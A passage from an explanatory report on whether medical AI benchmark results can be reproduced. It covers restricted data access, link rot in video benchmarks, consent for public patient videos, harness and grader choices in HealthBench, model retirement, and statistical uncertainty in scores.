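These figures are the archive's estimates and warnings, but measured waiting times exist for other health data. *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* reports obtaining 76 of the 86 datasets requested. Thirty open datasets arrived the same day, while controlled ones took nearly nine months to a year, partly because legal departments had to negotiate the agreements. *Accessing Anonymised Data from Ireland’s Maternal and Newborn Clinical Management System* reports that access to Irish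 maternity records typically takes 6 to 12 months.

PhysioNet is probably faster because everyone signs the same standard agreement, so lawyers don't have to negotiate. Even the 45-day wait it warns of is far shorter than the waits for the trial data. This matters for a benchmark because a developer who waits a year for the test cases may have replaced the model before they arrive.

### The case for control and the case against

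The Boston hospital's ethics board approved the sharing of patient records in MIMIC and waived the need for each patient's consent. Supporters of controlled access argue that patients are more likely to trust such an arrangement if the hospital can say who has the records and what those people have promised. This is plausible, although trust also depends on whether patients know the archive exists.

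Accountability is a more concrete benefit of controlled access. Each user has signed an agreement under their own name and promised to report any identifiers left in the data, while someone who downloads an open file anonymously has no such obligation to the hospital.

Controlled access also makes it somewhat easier to withdraw data. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and PhysioNet can block downloads of an older version of a dataset when a new one replaces it. The user's duties, including the ban on sharing, continue after the agreement ends, but none of the ten clauses requires the user to delete old copies. Withdrawal can damage a benchmark, because newcomers cannot reproduce a score on a version they cannot download.

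The main objection is that access is unequal. Besides the country blocks, the checks favour people affiliated with an institution. PhysioNet advises applicants to add an institutional email address to avoid delays, and the researchers who requested the 86 trial datasets thought their university's reputation had probably helped. A doctor in a small clinic or an independent programmer may find it harder to show a legitimate interest.

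The other objection is that few people can check the results. This objection is weaker for MIMIC than for most hospital data, because any qualified researcher outside the blocked groups can apply without paying or knowing the original team. Two of the three datasets in *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* are also on PhysioNet, but privacy law prevents the release of the third, which comes from a German hospital. Researchers who want a pseudonymous copy have to send a detailed project description to one of the paper's authors instead.

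PhysioNet's checks delay eligible researchers by some weeks, but they can still repeat the benchmark. The limits on company-run models and the country blocks do more harm because researchers can't get past them by waiting. The restrictions may also grow. MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25* reports that the PhysioNet team hopes to establish stronger oversight and accepts that it may give up some openness for privacy and security.

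### Analysing data without downloading them

A secure research environment is a computer system where approved users log in and run their code on the data. The host lets them take out only results, usually after checking that these reveal nothing about individuals. Because no copies of the data leave the system, the host can end someone's access completely, which PhysioNet cannot do once a user has downloaded the files.

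The N3C Enclave, which holds US records of COVID-19 patients, has provided controlled access on a large scale. According to *Associations between COVID-19 therapies and outcomes in rural and urban America*, more than 4,000 researchers from over 300 US institutions had access. Each institution had to sign an agreement with the government agency that runs the Enclave, and each researcher had to complete training and submit a request. The study used release 120 of the data. Other qualified users could repeat the analysis on the same release inside the Enclave, but they would have had to ask the study team for the code.

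Closing such an environment also stops all reruns, whereas people who have downloaded data from an archive can keep working if the archive goes down. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that N3C went fully offline on September 27, 2025, while the US health department consolidated its computer platforms, with reopening planned for 2026.

Running a language model inside a secure environment can be difficult. An open-weight model will work if the host has suitable graphics cards and lets users bring in large files. A company's model will work only if the host has arranged a connection that keeps the text within the environment's protections. The host could negotiate this once for all its users, which would be more reliable than each team checking a provider's settings. Benchmark makers can also run submitted models on hidden cases themselves, so outside teams need no access to the records.

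Cost is another obstacle. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (2026) gives the example of Statistics Netherlands, which requires institutions to get accreditation and charges them to use its secure environment. The paper also notes that data holders often have separate committees, so a project that needs several sources may need several approvals.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, is meant to reduce this duplication. National bodies will issue permits to reuse health records for purposes that include testing AI systems. Permit holders will work in secure environments and may take out only non-personal data. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on reuse do not apply until March 2029, so benchmark makers cannot yet rely on it. Once they can, a team with a permit could test a model on records from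 several countries, but anyone repeating the test would need a permit too.

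## What happens when a benchmark releases links instead of images or videos?

Benchmark makers who are not allowed to share images or videos can instead publish a pointer release, which contains their own questions and reference answers along with a link or identifier for each image or video. Users fetch the media themselves, so the benchmark depends on files that its makers do not control. It can shrink from one year to the next as the linked files disappear, a problem known as link rot.

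### Why benchmark makers publish links

One reason to release links is copyright. LVBench, a test of how well models understand long videos, gives users YouTube links to protect copyright, according to *MR. Video* (2025). A platform's terms may also restrict copying, even if the person who made the video would not mind.

Another reason to release links is the cost of bandwidth. *Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Incidents1M, a set of over a million disaster photographs, comes as links because of both copyright and bandwidth. However, *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that links shift the bandwidth cost to the original hosts, often public institutions, which may then be less willing to keep the files online.

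Links also let uploaders withdraw their videos without asking the benchmark's makers. If a mother deletes a video of her child from YouTube, later users of the benchmark cannot get it, which protects the child but also changes the test.

A link can lead to an open platform such as YouTube or to a research repository. On YouTube, each uploader can delete a video or make it private at any time. A repository usually has one curator, who intends to keep the files available and unchanged, but repositories fail too. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of datasets for systems that recommend products or films, found dead links for 23 (12.4%) of the 186 datasets with an identified source. When a repository closes, a benchmark can lose hundreds of cases at once.

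### Three medical benchmarks

*MEDHORIZON* (2026) presents 1,253 multiple-choice questions about 340 full-length recordings of surgery, endoscopy and ultrasound. The recordings total 759 hours and come from eight published research datasets. The developers release the questions, answers, prompts and scoring scripts. Where a source's terms forbid redistributing the recordings, they release pointers and instructions for rebuilding the set. Their table of sources calls each dataset a public asset but names no licence, so users have to look up the terms of all eight.

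A rebuilt copy has to match the original closely. One question is about which step of a gastric bypass is under way between seconds 2,952 and 2,982. If a user's copy is missing the first minute, those times fall in a different part of the operation. When a question's evidence appears at particular moments, it fills an average of 0.166% of the frames, or about six seconds in an hour, so even a ten-second shift could move it outside the stated times. The developers' filter rejects questions whose evidence falls after the end of the video, and users could run the same check on their copies.

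Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *M³-Med* from videos on public platforms. It has 12,747 questions about 3,748 Chinese and English videos that teach medical and health skills. Doctors wrote the questions, and medical students marked the part of the video that answers each one. To find videos, the team searched YouTube with keywords from the how-to site wikiHow, a method adapted from *A Dataset for Medical Instructional Video Classification and Question Answering* (2022), and sampled more from an existing collection. They acknowledge that using such videos may raise copyright issues for some applications. Anyone who has to download the videos from YouTube also depends on every uploader leaving them up.

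The M³-Med team also made subtitles for every video. Subtitles can remain available after a video is deleted, but they are a poor substitute for it. On the simpler English questions, the model Qwen2.5-VL averaged an overlap of 0.49 with the correct segment when given both video and subtitles, and 0.04 with subtitles alone.

*SpineBench* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) directs users to official repositories for its scans. The team wrote 304 items, mostly simulated consultations, from two public sets of spine scans, VerSe and Spark. They promise to release the text with an index, and users will download the scans themselves and run scripts to match them to the text. Users need the index because the team picked 25 slices from each scan under expert supervision, and users could not repeat that choice from a description.

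All 304 items are training data, however, and none is in SpineBench's 574-item test. If VerSe or Spark disappeared, the team's model would be harder to retrain, but no test score would change. But 250 of the test items (44%) come from hospital records, and Zhao and colleagues plan to release only a "representative" subset of the hospital data, under a data use agreement. They say this subset and the pointers will be enough to reproduce every reported result, which can be true only if the subset includes all 250 test items.

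### How much material disappears

The Self-Stimulatory Behaviour Dataset (SSBD), a medical dataset, began with 75 public videos of autistic children, 25 each of arm flapping, head banging and spinning. *Language-Assisted Deep Learning for Autistic Behaviors Recognition* (2022) reports that only 59 could still be obtained by 2022, a loss of 21%. The remaining videos were fairly balanced, with 19 of arm flapping and 20 each of head banging and spinning.

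The same researchers also tried to download a similar collection, ESBD, and obtained 89 videos. They give its original size as 99, but their counts for the four behaviours add up to 109, so either 10 or 20 videos were missing. By those counts, the number of head-banging videos fell from 24 to 16, while all 13 videos of hand actions were still available.

A later paper may not mention that some linked videos are no longer available. *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification* (2026) still describes SSBD as a set of 75 videos. Two papers can therefore report "SSBD" results from different videos, and a reader can't tell without a list of the videos each one used.

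A more recent count comes from *CineMME* (Liu, Du et al., 2026), a film benchmark rather than a medical one. In July 2026, the team requested YouTube's information on all 975 source videos and found 50 (5.1%) unavailable, which left 1,575 of the 1,600 multiple-choice questions. The loss may be larger for some users, because YouTube can return information about a video that is blocked in some countries or requires a login. People may also delete medical videos for different reasons, and at a different rate, than film clips.

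### What missing cases do to a score

If a fraction m of the cases has disappeared and a model scores s on the rest, its score on the full set would have been (1 − m)s + mu, where u is its unknown accuracy on the missing cases. Since u is between 0 and 1, the full score is between (1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m. For CineMME's multiple-choice questions, m is 25/1,600, or about 1.6%. A model that scores 70% on the remaining questions would have scored between 68.9% and 70.5% on all of them.

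Missing cases also make it harder to rank models. SSBD has lost 16 videos and has 59 left. If one model classifies 17 more of the remaining videos correctly than another, it must also be ahead on the full set. With a smaller lead, the missing videos could erase or reverse it. In general, if a fraction m of the cases is missing, the lead in accuracy on the remaining cases has to exceed m/(1 − m) to guarantee the ranking. The table applies both calculations to the counted losses and to the hypothetical loss of REAL-Colon, the colonoscopy recordings in MedHorizon.

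| Missing cases | Share missing | Full score if the model gets 70% on the rest | Lead on the rest that guarantees a lead overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CineMME: 25 of 1,600 multiple-choice questions | 1.6% | 68.9–70.5% | More than 1.6 points |
| ESBD: 20 of 109 videos | 18.3% | 57.2–75.5% | More than 22.5 points |
| SSBD: 16 of 75 videos | 21.3% | 55.1–76.4% | More than 27.1 points |
| MedHorizon without REAL-Colon: 251 of 1,253 questions | 20.0% | 56.0–76.0% | More than 25.0 points |

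These are the worst cases. If the missing items are about as hard as the others, the score will hardly change. The calculation also assumes that losing some items doesn't change how hard the rest are, which is not always true. In one M³-Med task, the model must first find the right video in a large collection and then the right segment. Each deleted video removes a wrong choice, so the remaining questions become easier.

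### Why losses are rarely random

Linked videos may become unavailable for reasons related to what they show. A parent may remove a recording because the child's face is visible, and a platform may restrict a graphic operation. When a hospital closes its channel, the benchmark loses all the channel's videos, which show that hospital's particular equipment and patients.

The measured differences are mostly small. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 web images that failed to download with 1,000 that succeeded. The failed ones were slightly larger on average, contained more faces and had higher quality scores. CineMME lost 1.6% of its multiple-choice questions but 6.0% of its videos for locating speech and speakers. ESBD's losses were more uneven, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the pattern.

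A model's score can rise even if the model hasn't improved, when a benchmark loses a larger share of its hard videos than of its easy ones. Suppose a model correctly classifies 45% of ESBD's head-banging videos and 90% of the others. It would score 80.1% on the original 109 videos but 81.9% on the remaining 89, because a larger share of the head-banging videos has disappeared.

When a benchmark links to repositories, it loses data a whole dataset at a time. REAL-Colon supplies 39 of MedHorizon's 340 videos but a fifth of its questions. It is also the only source with labels for bowel lesions and bowel preparation, so losing it would remove six of the benchmark's 13 kinds of question. Galar, a set of capsule endoscopy recordings, supplies 46% of the hours but 5% of the questions. A statement such as "5% of the benchmark is missing" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the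 5% refers to videos, hours or questions.

### What benchmark makers can do about link rot

Makers can publish a checksum, or hash, for each file so that users can tell whether their copy is identical to the original. This catches problems that a file count would miss, such as partial downloads and error pages saved as images, which Giano and colleagues had to guard against when they rebuilt part of Incidents1M. Checksums suit repositories, whose files should stay the same. They work less well for YouTube, which can supply the same video in several resolutions and formats, each with a different checksum. For these videos, makers can also publish the length and a few reference frames for users to compare by eye.

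Start and end times identify a clip in a linked video more reliably than frame numbers, which depend on the frame rate. *Towards Automatic Screening of Typical and Atypical Behaviors in Children With Autism* (2019) links to the original YouTube postings and gives frame numbers for each clip. Frame 750 comes 25 seconds into a video at 30 frames per second, but 30 seconds into a copy at 25 frames per second.

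Keeping archived copies is the only one of these measures that can restore a lost case. Meyer and colleagues keep copies of all 12.4 million images in their dataset, which they can do because they chose only images marked as public domain or CC0. Few medical videos have such terms. Public web archives are an unreliable backup, since *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* found records there for only 21.3% of 1,000 dead image links.

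Archiving also takes control away from the uploader, unless the archive has its own way to remove files. On Meyer and colleagues' platform, anyone can flag an image, which hides it immediately until someone reviews it. A medical archive could offer the same option to patients and their families.

Benchmark makers can keep a copy of a video that is not in the public domain if the uploader gives permission. Asking takes time, and some uploaders will not reply or do not own everything in the video. If makers use only the videos they get permission for, their benchmark will be smaller but much more stable.

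Makers can also replace lost cases. Meyer and colleagues choose a substitute that resembles the lost image in content, size and quality. Giano and colleagues took the next working link until they had 100,000 images. Either method can be adequate for training data, but a replacement in a test set needs a new expert label, and earlier models have no score on it. *Introducing SSBD+ Dataset with a Convolutional Pipeline for detecting Self-Stimulatory Behaviours* (2023) describes 35 new YouTube videos for SSBD, labelled by medical experts at an autism centre in Bengaluru. The additions make the dataset more useful for training, but results on the enlarged set are not comparable with the original results, and the new videos can also disappear.

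The easiest remedy for broken links is a dated list of the files that were unavailable. *MR. Video* names four LVBench videos that were unavailable on March 1, 2025, and leaves them out of its evaluation. Anyone with earlier models' answers to each question can remove the same four videos and compare all the models on identical cases. The list makes clear which cases each score covers, though it does not recover the lost material. Every team that tests a model on linked media should publish such a list, since it already knows which downloads failed.

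### Does a public video of a patient imply consent?

*Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification* states that parents or caregivers consented to post SSBD's videos on the internet and that the research did not need review board approval. Consent to post a video is narrower than consent to its use in a benchmark, and the child filmed may have been too young to give either. A parent may have posted the video to ask other families for advice. The benchmark's makers then label the child's behaviour, list the video for researchers and encourage others to test software on it.

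A link can also reveal more than a copy would. Hospitals remove names from scans before release, but a YouTube link to a video of a child may lead to the family's account, with its name, comments and other videos. Anyone who follows the link can then connect the family to the benchmark's label, which records what an expert saw in the child.

Supporters of such datasets can reply that the families chose to make the videos public and can still delete them. Deleting a video stops new users from getting it, which is an advantage over releasing a copy. But it does not affect people who have already downloaded the video, and parents who have never heard of the benchmark have no reason to delete anything.

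The concern is weaker for the other medical benchmarks. M³-Med uses instructional videos, whose presenters usually meant to teach the public. MedHorizon's recordings come from research datasets and mostly show the inside of the body, so the question there is whether the original hospitals had permission to share them.

Public availability is not enough to establish consent for home videos of patients. Benchmark makers should at least forbid users to identify the people shown, as Liu, Du and colleagues already do for the faces in CineMME's film clips. Asking the families for consent would be better, and is feasible for a set of 75 videos. The same message could request permission to keep a copy, so that the benchmark would no longer depend on the link.

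## Does the same evaluation code give the same score twice?

A team that has every case and permission to use it still needs the evaluation harness to turn a model's answers into a score. Two teams that run the same harness on the same model should get almost identical scores, and in the best-documented medical examples they do. Scores differ more when someone rewrites a step of the harness or replaces the model that grades free-text answers.

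### One case from image to score

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used editing software to remove lesions from scans and then asked models whether the lesions were there. Their benchmark, MedScope-Bench, has 507 cases and 1,115 images, because most cases appear in several versions.

For example, the harness may receive a colonoscopy image from which the software has erased a polyp. It shrinks the image so that the longer side is at most 768 pixels, then sends it to the model with fixed instructions and the question "Is there a polyp in this image?" The model may enlarge a region or adjust the contrast up to three times in total before it answers.

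Sampling settings control how random a language model's answers are. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely word. Gurram and colleagues ran six open-weight models at temperature zero on their own computers, but ran nine commercial models at the providers' default settings.

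The harness then looks for the tag that marks the final answer and sorts the reply into one of four classes: finding present, finding absent, referral to someone else, or request for a better image. If a request to the model fails, the harness repeats it up to six times before scoring the answer as unreadable. For an erased polyp, "absent" and a referral both count as denying the lesion.

The last step averages the model's answers to get the main score. This is the share of erased images in which the model reports the lesion absent, minus the same share for control edits, in which the software fills a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion unchanged. The researchers' own small model, MedScope-4B, reported the lesion absent in 90.4% of the 219 erased images and 14.6% of the 219 control edits, so its score is 0.904 − 0.146 = 0.758.

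In a rerun with the publicly released model and code, MedScope-4B scored 0.763, and 1,102 of its 1,115 decisions were the same as before. The score differs from the original by the equivalent of one image in 219, so the 13 changed decisions must have mostly involved images that don't count towards this score, or cancelled each other out. Gurram and colleagues report the rerun themselves, so it doesn't show that outsiders could reproduce the result. However, they have released the model's weights, the code, the software versions and scripts that rebuild the test images from their public sources, which is what outsiders would need to try.

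### Where honest choices change the score

A team that writes its own harness from a paper's description has to guess some of these steps. It could reasonably send full-size images, for example, or count a referral as a wrong answer. Several medical studies have measured how much such choices matter.

One choice in the evaluation code is how much of a conversation the model sees. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 525-case benchmark for clinicians' questions, has 115 cases with a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. If the code passes on only the last message, the model has to guess what the table is about. In *MDIA*, switching to the full conversation raised an unchanged system's score from 61.0% to 66.0% with one grader and from 52.2% to 58.5% with another. *MDIA* attributes the last-message rule to OpenAI's standard code, but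 *InclusionMed* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, describes the task as writing the next reply in a conversation of one or more turns.

Answer extraction can distort scores even on multiple-choice tests. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares open models before and after medical training. Its harness accepts only an option letter that follows the word "Answer" and counts anything else as wrong. The harness could not read 6.4% of OLMo-2-32B's answers before training and 0.6% after. The model's average score rose by 4.9 points with this harness but by only 1.7 with more lenient answer extraction, so about two-thirds of the apparent medical progress was better formatting. EuroLLM-9B's score fell by 0.2 points with the strict harness but rose by 1.7 with lenient extraction.

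Evaluations also need a rule for whether to count refusals. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, and Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal to ten of them. It scored 62.0% with the refusals included and 63.1% without them.

The settings of the model under test affect the score more. *MeditronFO* quotes OpenAI figures in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scores 53.0% on HealthBench at low reasoning effort and 57.6% at high effort. If a published score is reported with only the model's name, someone rerunning the test could get a result nearly five points different without knowing why.

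### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the most widely used medical benchmark with free-text answers. OpenAI produced its 5,000 conversations partly with language models and partly by having people try to find models' weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the median conversation has 11 criteria and that the grader is GPT-4.1.

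Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if it describes a fault. The grader considers one criterion at a time and returns a verdict of met or not met, so a full run takes tens of thousands of verdicts. The score for one conversation is:

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (sum of the positive points available)

The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own version of the code. The documentation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, includes an invented case about a woman with diabetes who is afraid of insulin injections. A model might explain the treatment well but ignore her fear and make up a clinical fact.

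| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Explains safety monitoring | 7 | Met | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | Not met | 0 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about the dose | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | Met | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | Not met | 0 |

The answer earns 8 of 22 possible points, or 36%. If the grader misses the made-up fact, the answer earns 16 of 22, or 73%. An answer with only made-up facts scores −36%.

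HealthBench averages the scores of all the conversations and reports a negative average as zero. If one answer scores 73% and another −36%, the average is 18%, but a harness that raised negative scores to zero before averaging would report 36%. Reporting negative averages as zero also hides differences among weak models. In a chart published with GPT-5, OpenAI gives GPT-4o a score of 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, so readers can't tell how far below zero the average was.

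OpenAI has since added a length adjustment to HealthBench scores, because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so its score falls from 64.2% to 50.9%. This moves it from ahead of GPT-5.2 to almost six points behind.

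*MeditronFO* also adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, but it uses the rate that OpenAI's card gives for HealthBench Professional, 1.47 points per 500 characters. Medical training raised the score of one of its models, Apertus-70B, by 10.0 points before the adjustment and 4.6 points after. With OpenAI's rate for HealthBench itself, the adjusted score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. Readers therefore need the raw score and the average length as well as the adjusted score.

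### How well graders agree with physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against those of physicians and published the physicians' verdicts, so other teams can test their own graders. The set covers 34 criteria on important behaviours, and two to five physicians judged each answer. *MeditronFO* used 29,511 of these judgements to test an open-weight grader, Gemma-4-31B. It scored the grader by macro F1, which averages accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts so the more common verdict does not dominate. Gemma scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against their colleagues.

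The grader is therefore about as reliable as a physician on these criteria, but physicians often disagree about them. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, found the same pattern with nine grader settings on 77 cases. The graders' F1 against the physicians' agreed verdicts ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, while the F1 between two physicians was 0.756. Even so, a grader's score for a single case was off by 14 to 26 points on average. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of cases, but a grader that consistently scores too high raises every average.

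A grader that agrees with physicians on every criterion can still miss an error that no criterion mentions. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a clinical error, such as a wrong dose, into model answers and had the grader score both versions. On HealthBench, the two versions tied in 58% of pairs, and the version with the error scored higher in 11%. On HealthBench Professional, 89% of pairs tied. A HealthBench score can therefore be highly repeatable and still fail to reflect mistakes that would matter to a patient.

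### What happens when the grader changes

The best tests of a new grader regrade saved answers, so that only the grading differs. *Health-SCORE* (2026) found almost no effect from replacing GPT-4.1 with another OpenAI model, o3. *Judging the Judges* (2026) replaced GPT-4o mini with a model from a different company, GLM-5.3-Flash, and every score fell. Other studies found larger differences.

| Study | Answers graded | Graders compared | Difference in score |
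|---|---|---|---|
| *Health-SCORE* | GPT-5 on HealthBench | GPT-4.1 and o3 | At most 0.9 points on any of five aspects |
| *MDIA* | One system on HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 points |
| *Judging the Judges* | Seven models on 3,931 English conversations | GPT-4o mini and GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.7 to 5.1 points |
| *MeditronFO* | gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench | Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.4 points; 15.8 on the Hard subset |
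| Flathers and colleagues | 20 models on 610 conversations | GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 points between the strictest and most lenient, on average |

Rankings are more stable than scores. Flathers and colleagues' three graders ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of at least 0.92. A ranking from one grader is therefore fairly trustworthy, at least when the models differ widely in ability, but a comparison of scores from different graders is not.

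Two of these studies suggest that teams can't correct for a strict grader by adding a fixed number of points. In *Judging the Judges*, the largest drop was for a model that researchers had trained to score well with another GPT grader. It fell from fifth place to sixth and finished almost level with the last model. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma gave gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported for the full HealthBench and 11.6 points more on the Hard subset, but 6.4 points less on the Consensus subset, which uses only the 34 criteria that physicians agreed were important. The researchers generated new answers for this comparison, so the grader may not account for all of the difference. But their low-effort run scored higher than OpenAI's high-effort run on the full and Hard sets, which is hard to explain unless the grader contributed.

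Graders also agree more on concrete questions than on matters of judgement. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave answers the same overall label (correct, partly correct or incorrect) 51.6% of the time. They agreed more on whether an answer followed instructions (Cohen's kappa 0.64) than on whether it expressed uncertainty properly (kappa 0.19).

### The UK version of HealthBench

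The UK AI Security Institute's code uses OpenAI's conversations, criteria and formula, but its default grader is GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4.1. It also sets the grader's temperature to zero, while OpenAI's default is 0.5. Inspect Evals publishes its results beside those in OpenAI's paper.

| Test | Model | OpenAI's paper | UK version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all 5,000 conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 22% |
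| | GPT-4o | 32% | 32% |
| HealthBench, 250 conversations | o3 | 60% | 50.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 46.6% |
| | o1 | 42% | 39.8% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 38.7% |
| Hard, 250 conversations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 24.3% |
| | o1 | 8% | 18.0% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 20.5% |
| Consensus, error rate on 250 conversations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 19.4% |
| | o1 | 8% | 20.1% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12% | 21.8% |

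The standard error for 250 conversations is about two points, so chance explains the small differences but not the large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the Hard subset is ten times the published figure. The grader is the most obvious cause, though not the only possible one. The UK team also had to use a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had withdrawn the one in the paper.

The UK team had tested three possible graders against the physicians' verdicts and kept GPT-4o mini because it found no significant difference among the three. Such a test can miss differences in leniency, because two graders can agree with physicians equally often even if one errs by being too generous and the other by being too harsh.

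HealthBench scores repeat well with the original grader, GPT-4.1. Flathers and colleagues used that grader and OpenAI's settings to rerun OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 Hard conversations, and got 15.7% against the published 16%. Users of the UK version can choose the same grader with a single option, for as long as OpenAI offers it.

### How much of a difference is chance?

A model that gets 70% of 500 cases right has a standard error of about two points by the usual formula for right-or-wrong answers, so its true rate is probably between 66% and 74%. HealthBench scores are not simply right or wrong, so researchers usually estimate their uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw 5,000 conversations at random from the benchmark's 5,000, allowing repeats, and compute the average score. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the average varies. If several images come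 from one patient or case, as in MedScope-Bench, they have to draw whole cases, because a model tends to get related images all right or all wrong.

Comparing two models on the same cases needs a different calculation, based only on the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A gets 350 of 500 cases right (70%) and model B gets 330 (66%). Their intervals overlap, and a test that treated them as two separate samples would be inconclusive, with a standard error of 2.9 points on the four-point gap. If only A is right on 30 cases and only B on 10, the paired calculation gives a standard error of 1.3 points, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. If the split is 110 to 90, the gap is still four points, but one at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

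A reader can calculate the interval for the paired difference between two models only with each model's result on each case. In the mental health study by Flathers and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 62.0% (interval 59.8% to 64.1%) and Claude Fable 5 scored 59.1% (interval 56.9% to 61.3%). These intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 2.9 points (interval 1.3 to 4.5), so Opus 5 was clearly better on these conversations.

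Repeated runs measure how much the score changes when the cases stay the same. Suppose a model always gives the same result on 400 of 500 cases but is right only half the time on the other 100. Its score then has a standard deviation of one percentage point from run to run, and two runs could easily differ by two points although nothing has changed. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation. If a team runs each model once with each of several prompts and reports only the best score, that score may be the highest by chance.

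Graders vary from run to run as well. *MoveBench* (2026), a test of advice on sport and health, ran each of its graders three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were 0.99, 0.90 and 0.81, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's had a standard deviation about half as large. Setting the temperature to zero helps but is not always possible, because some providers don't let users change it for their reasoning models. Even at zero, small differences in how computers do the arithmetic can change a word of the output and then everything that follows it.

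In the MedScope results, the choice of test cases created much more uncertainty than rerunning or retraining the model. Rerunning the model changed its score by 0.005, and retraining it from two other random starting points gave 0.744 and 0.731. The interval for the choice of test cases ran from 0.701 to 0.815. Gurram and colleagues report these separately. They ran each of the nine commercial models only once, so it is unknown how much those scores would vary between runs.

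### Retired and changing models

GPT-4.1 can still grade HealthBench, but only for a few more weeks. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though it announced no change to the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026). As of November 18, 2026, OpenAI's retirement list gives a shutdown date of January 14, 2027. GPT-4o mini, the UK version's default grader, shuts down the same day, and o3, which judged SDBench's diagnoses in 2025, shuts down on December 11, 2026. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. It may let some developers pay for dedicated access after a shutdown, but few academic teams could rely on that.

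OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1 in general use. A team that follows this advice for the HealthBench grader should expect its scores to shift by an unknown amount. A newer model may also be unusable as a grader. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) could not use GPT-5.5 to grade HealthBench because OpenAI's content filter rejected every request. The paper used GPT-4.1 mini instead and wrongly described it as OpenAI's reference grader. A reader who trusted that description would rerun the benchmark with the wrong model.

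HealthBench Professional has a newer grader, a dated version of GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI's November list gives no shutdown date for it. OpenAI now recommends this benchmark for the strongest models because it believes HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for them. Switching benchmarks solves the immediate problem, but GPT-5.4 will presumably be retired too. An open-weight grader lasts longer because users can keep a copy. *JHealthBench-L* uses an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, as one of its two graders. In the paper's tests, Qwen3.8-27B agreed with physicians as well as any commercial model did. It did best with its reasoning mode off, so a release has to record the grader's settings as well as its weights.

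A provider can also change a model without retiring it. Many services offer both a general name, such as "gpt-5", and a dated version, and the general name may later point to a different version. OpenAI warns in its June 2026 system card that its scores for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those it published earlier. In that card, GPT-5 scores 63.1% on HealthBench before the length adjustment, while "gpt-5-thinking" scores 67.2% in the chart OpenAI published with GPT-5. The difference could come from the model, the reasoning effort or the grading, and outsiders cannot tell which.

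### What saved answers can and cannot repair

Benchmark makers can prevent much of this damage by publishing every model answer and every grader verdict. If the grader is no longer available, another team can grade the same answers with a new one. If the harness misread some answers, anyone can correct the extraction and recompute the score. Readers can also run paired comparisons and add or remove a length adjustment. Flathers and colleagues define their mental health benchmark as a list of HealthBench conversations, so a developer with saved results for the full benchmark can compute a mental health score without a new run.

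Until the old grader, GPT-4.1, shuts down on January 14, a team can have both it and its intended successor grade the same saved answers, then publish both sets of verdicts. The team should include answers from many models, not only its own, because the difference between graders varies with the model and the type of criterion. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to compare the two graders on new answers.

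Saved answers cannot show how a model would respond to a different prompt, a new case or a larger image. They cannot make up for text the model never saw, such as the first half of a conversation. If the team saved only one run, they also cannot show how much the model's answers vary. The nine commercial models in the MedScope study answered between October 31 and November 26, 2026. Readers will be able to use the released answers to check the published scores for years, but once the providers withdraw the models, nobody can test whether they would give the same answers again.

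## Can new models be compared fairly with the published baselines?

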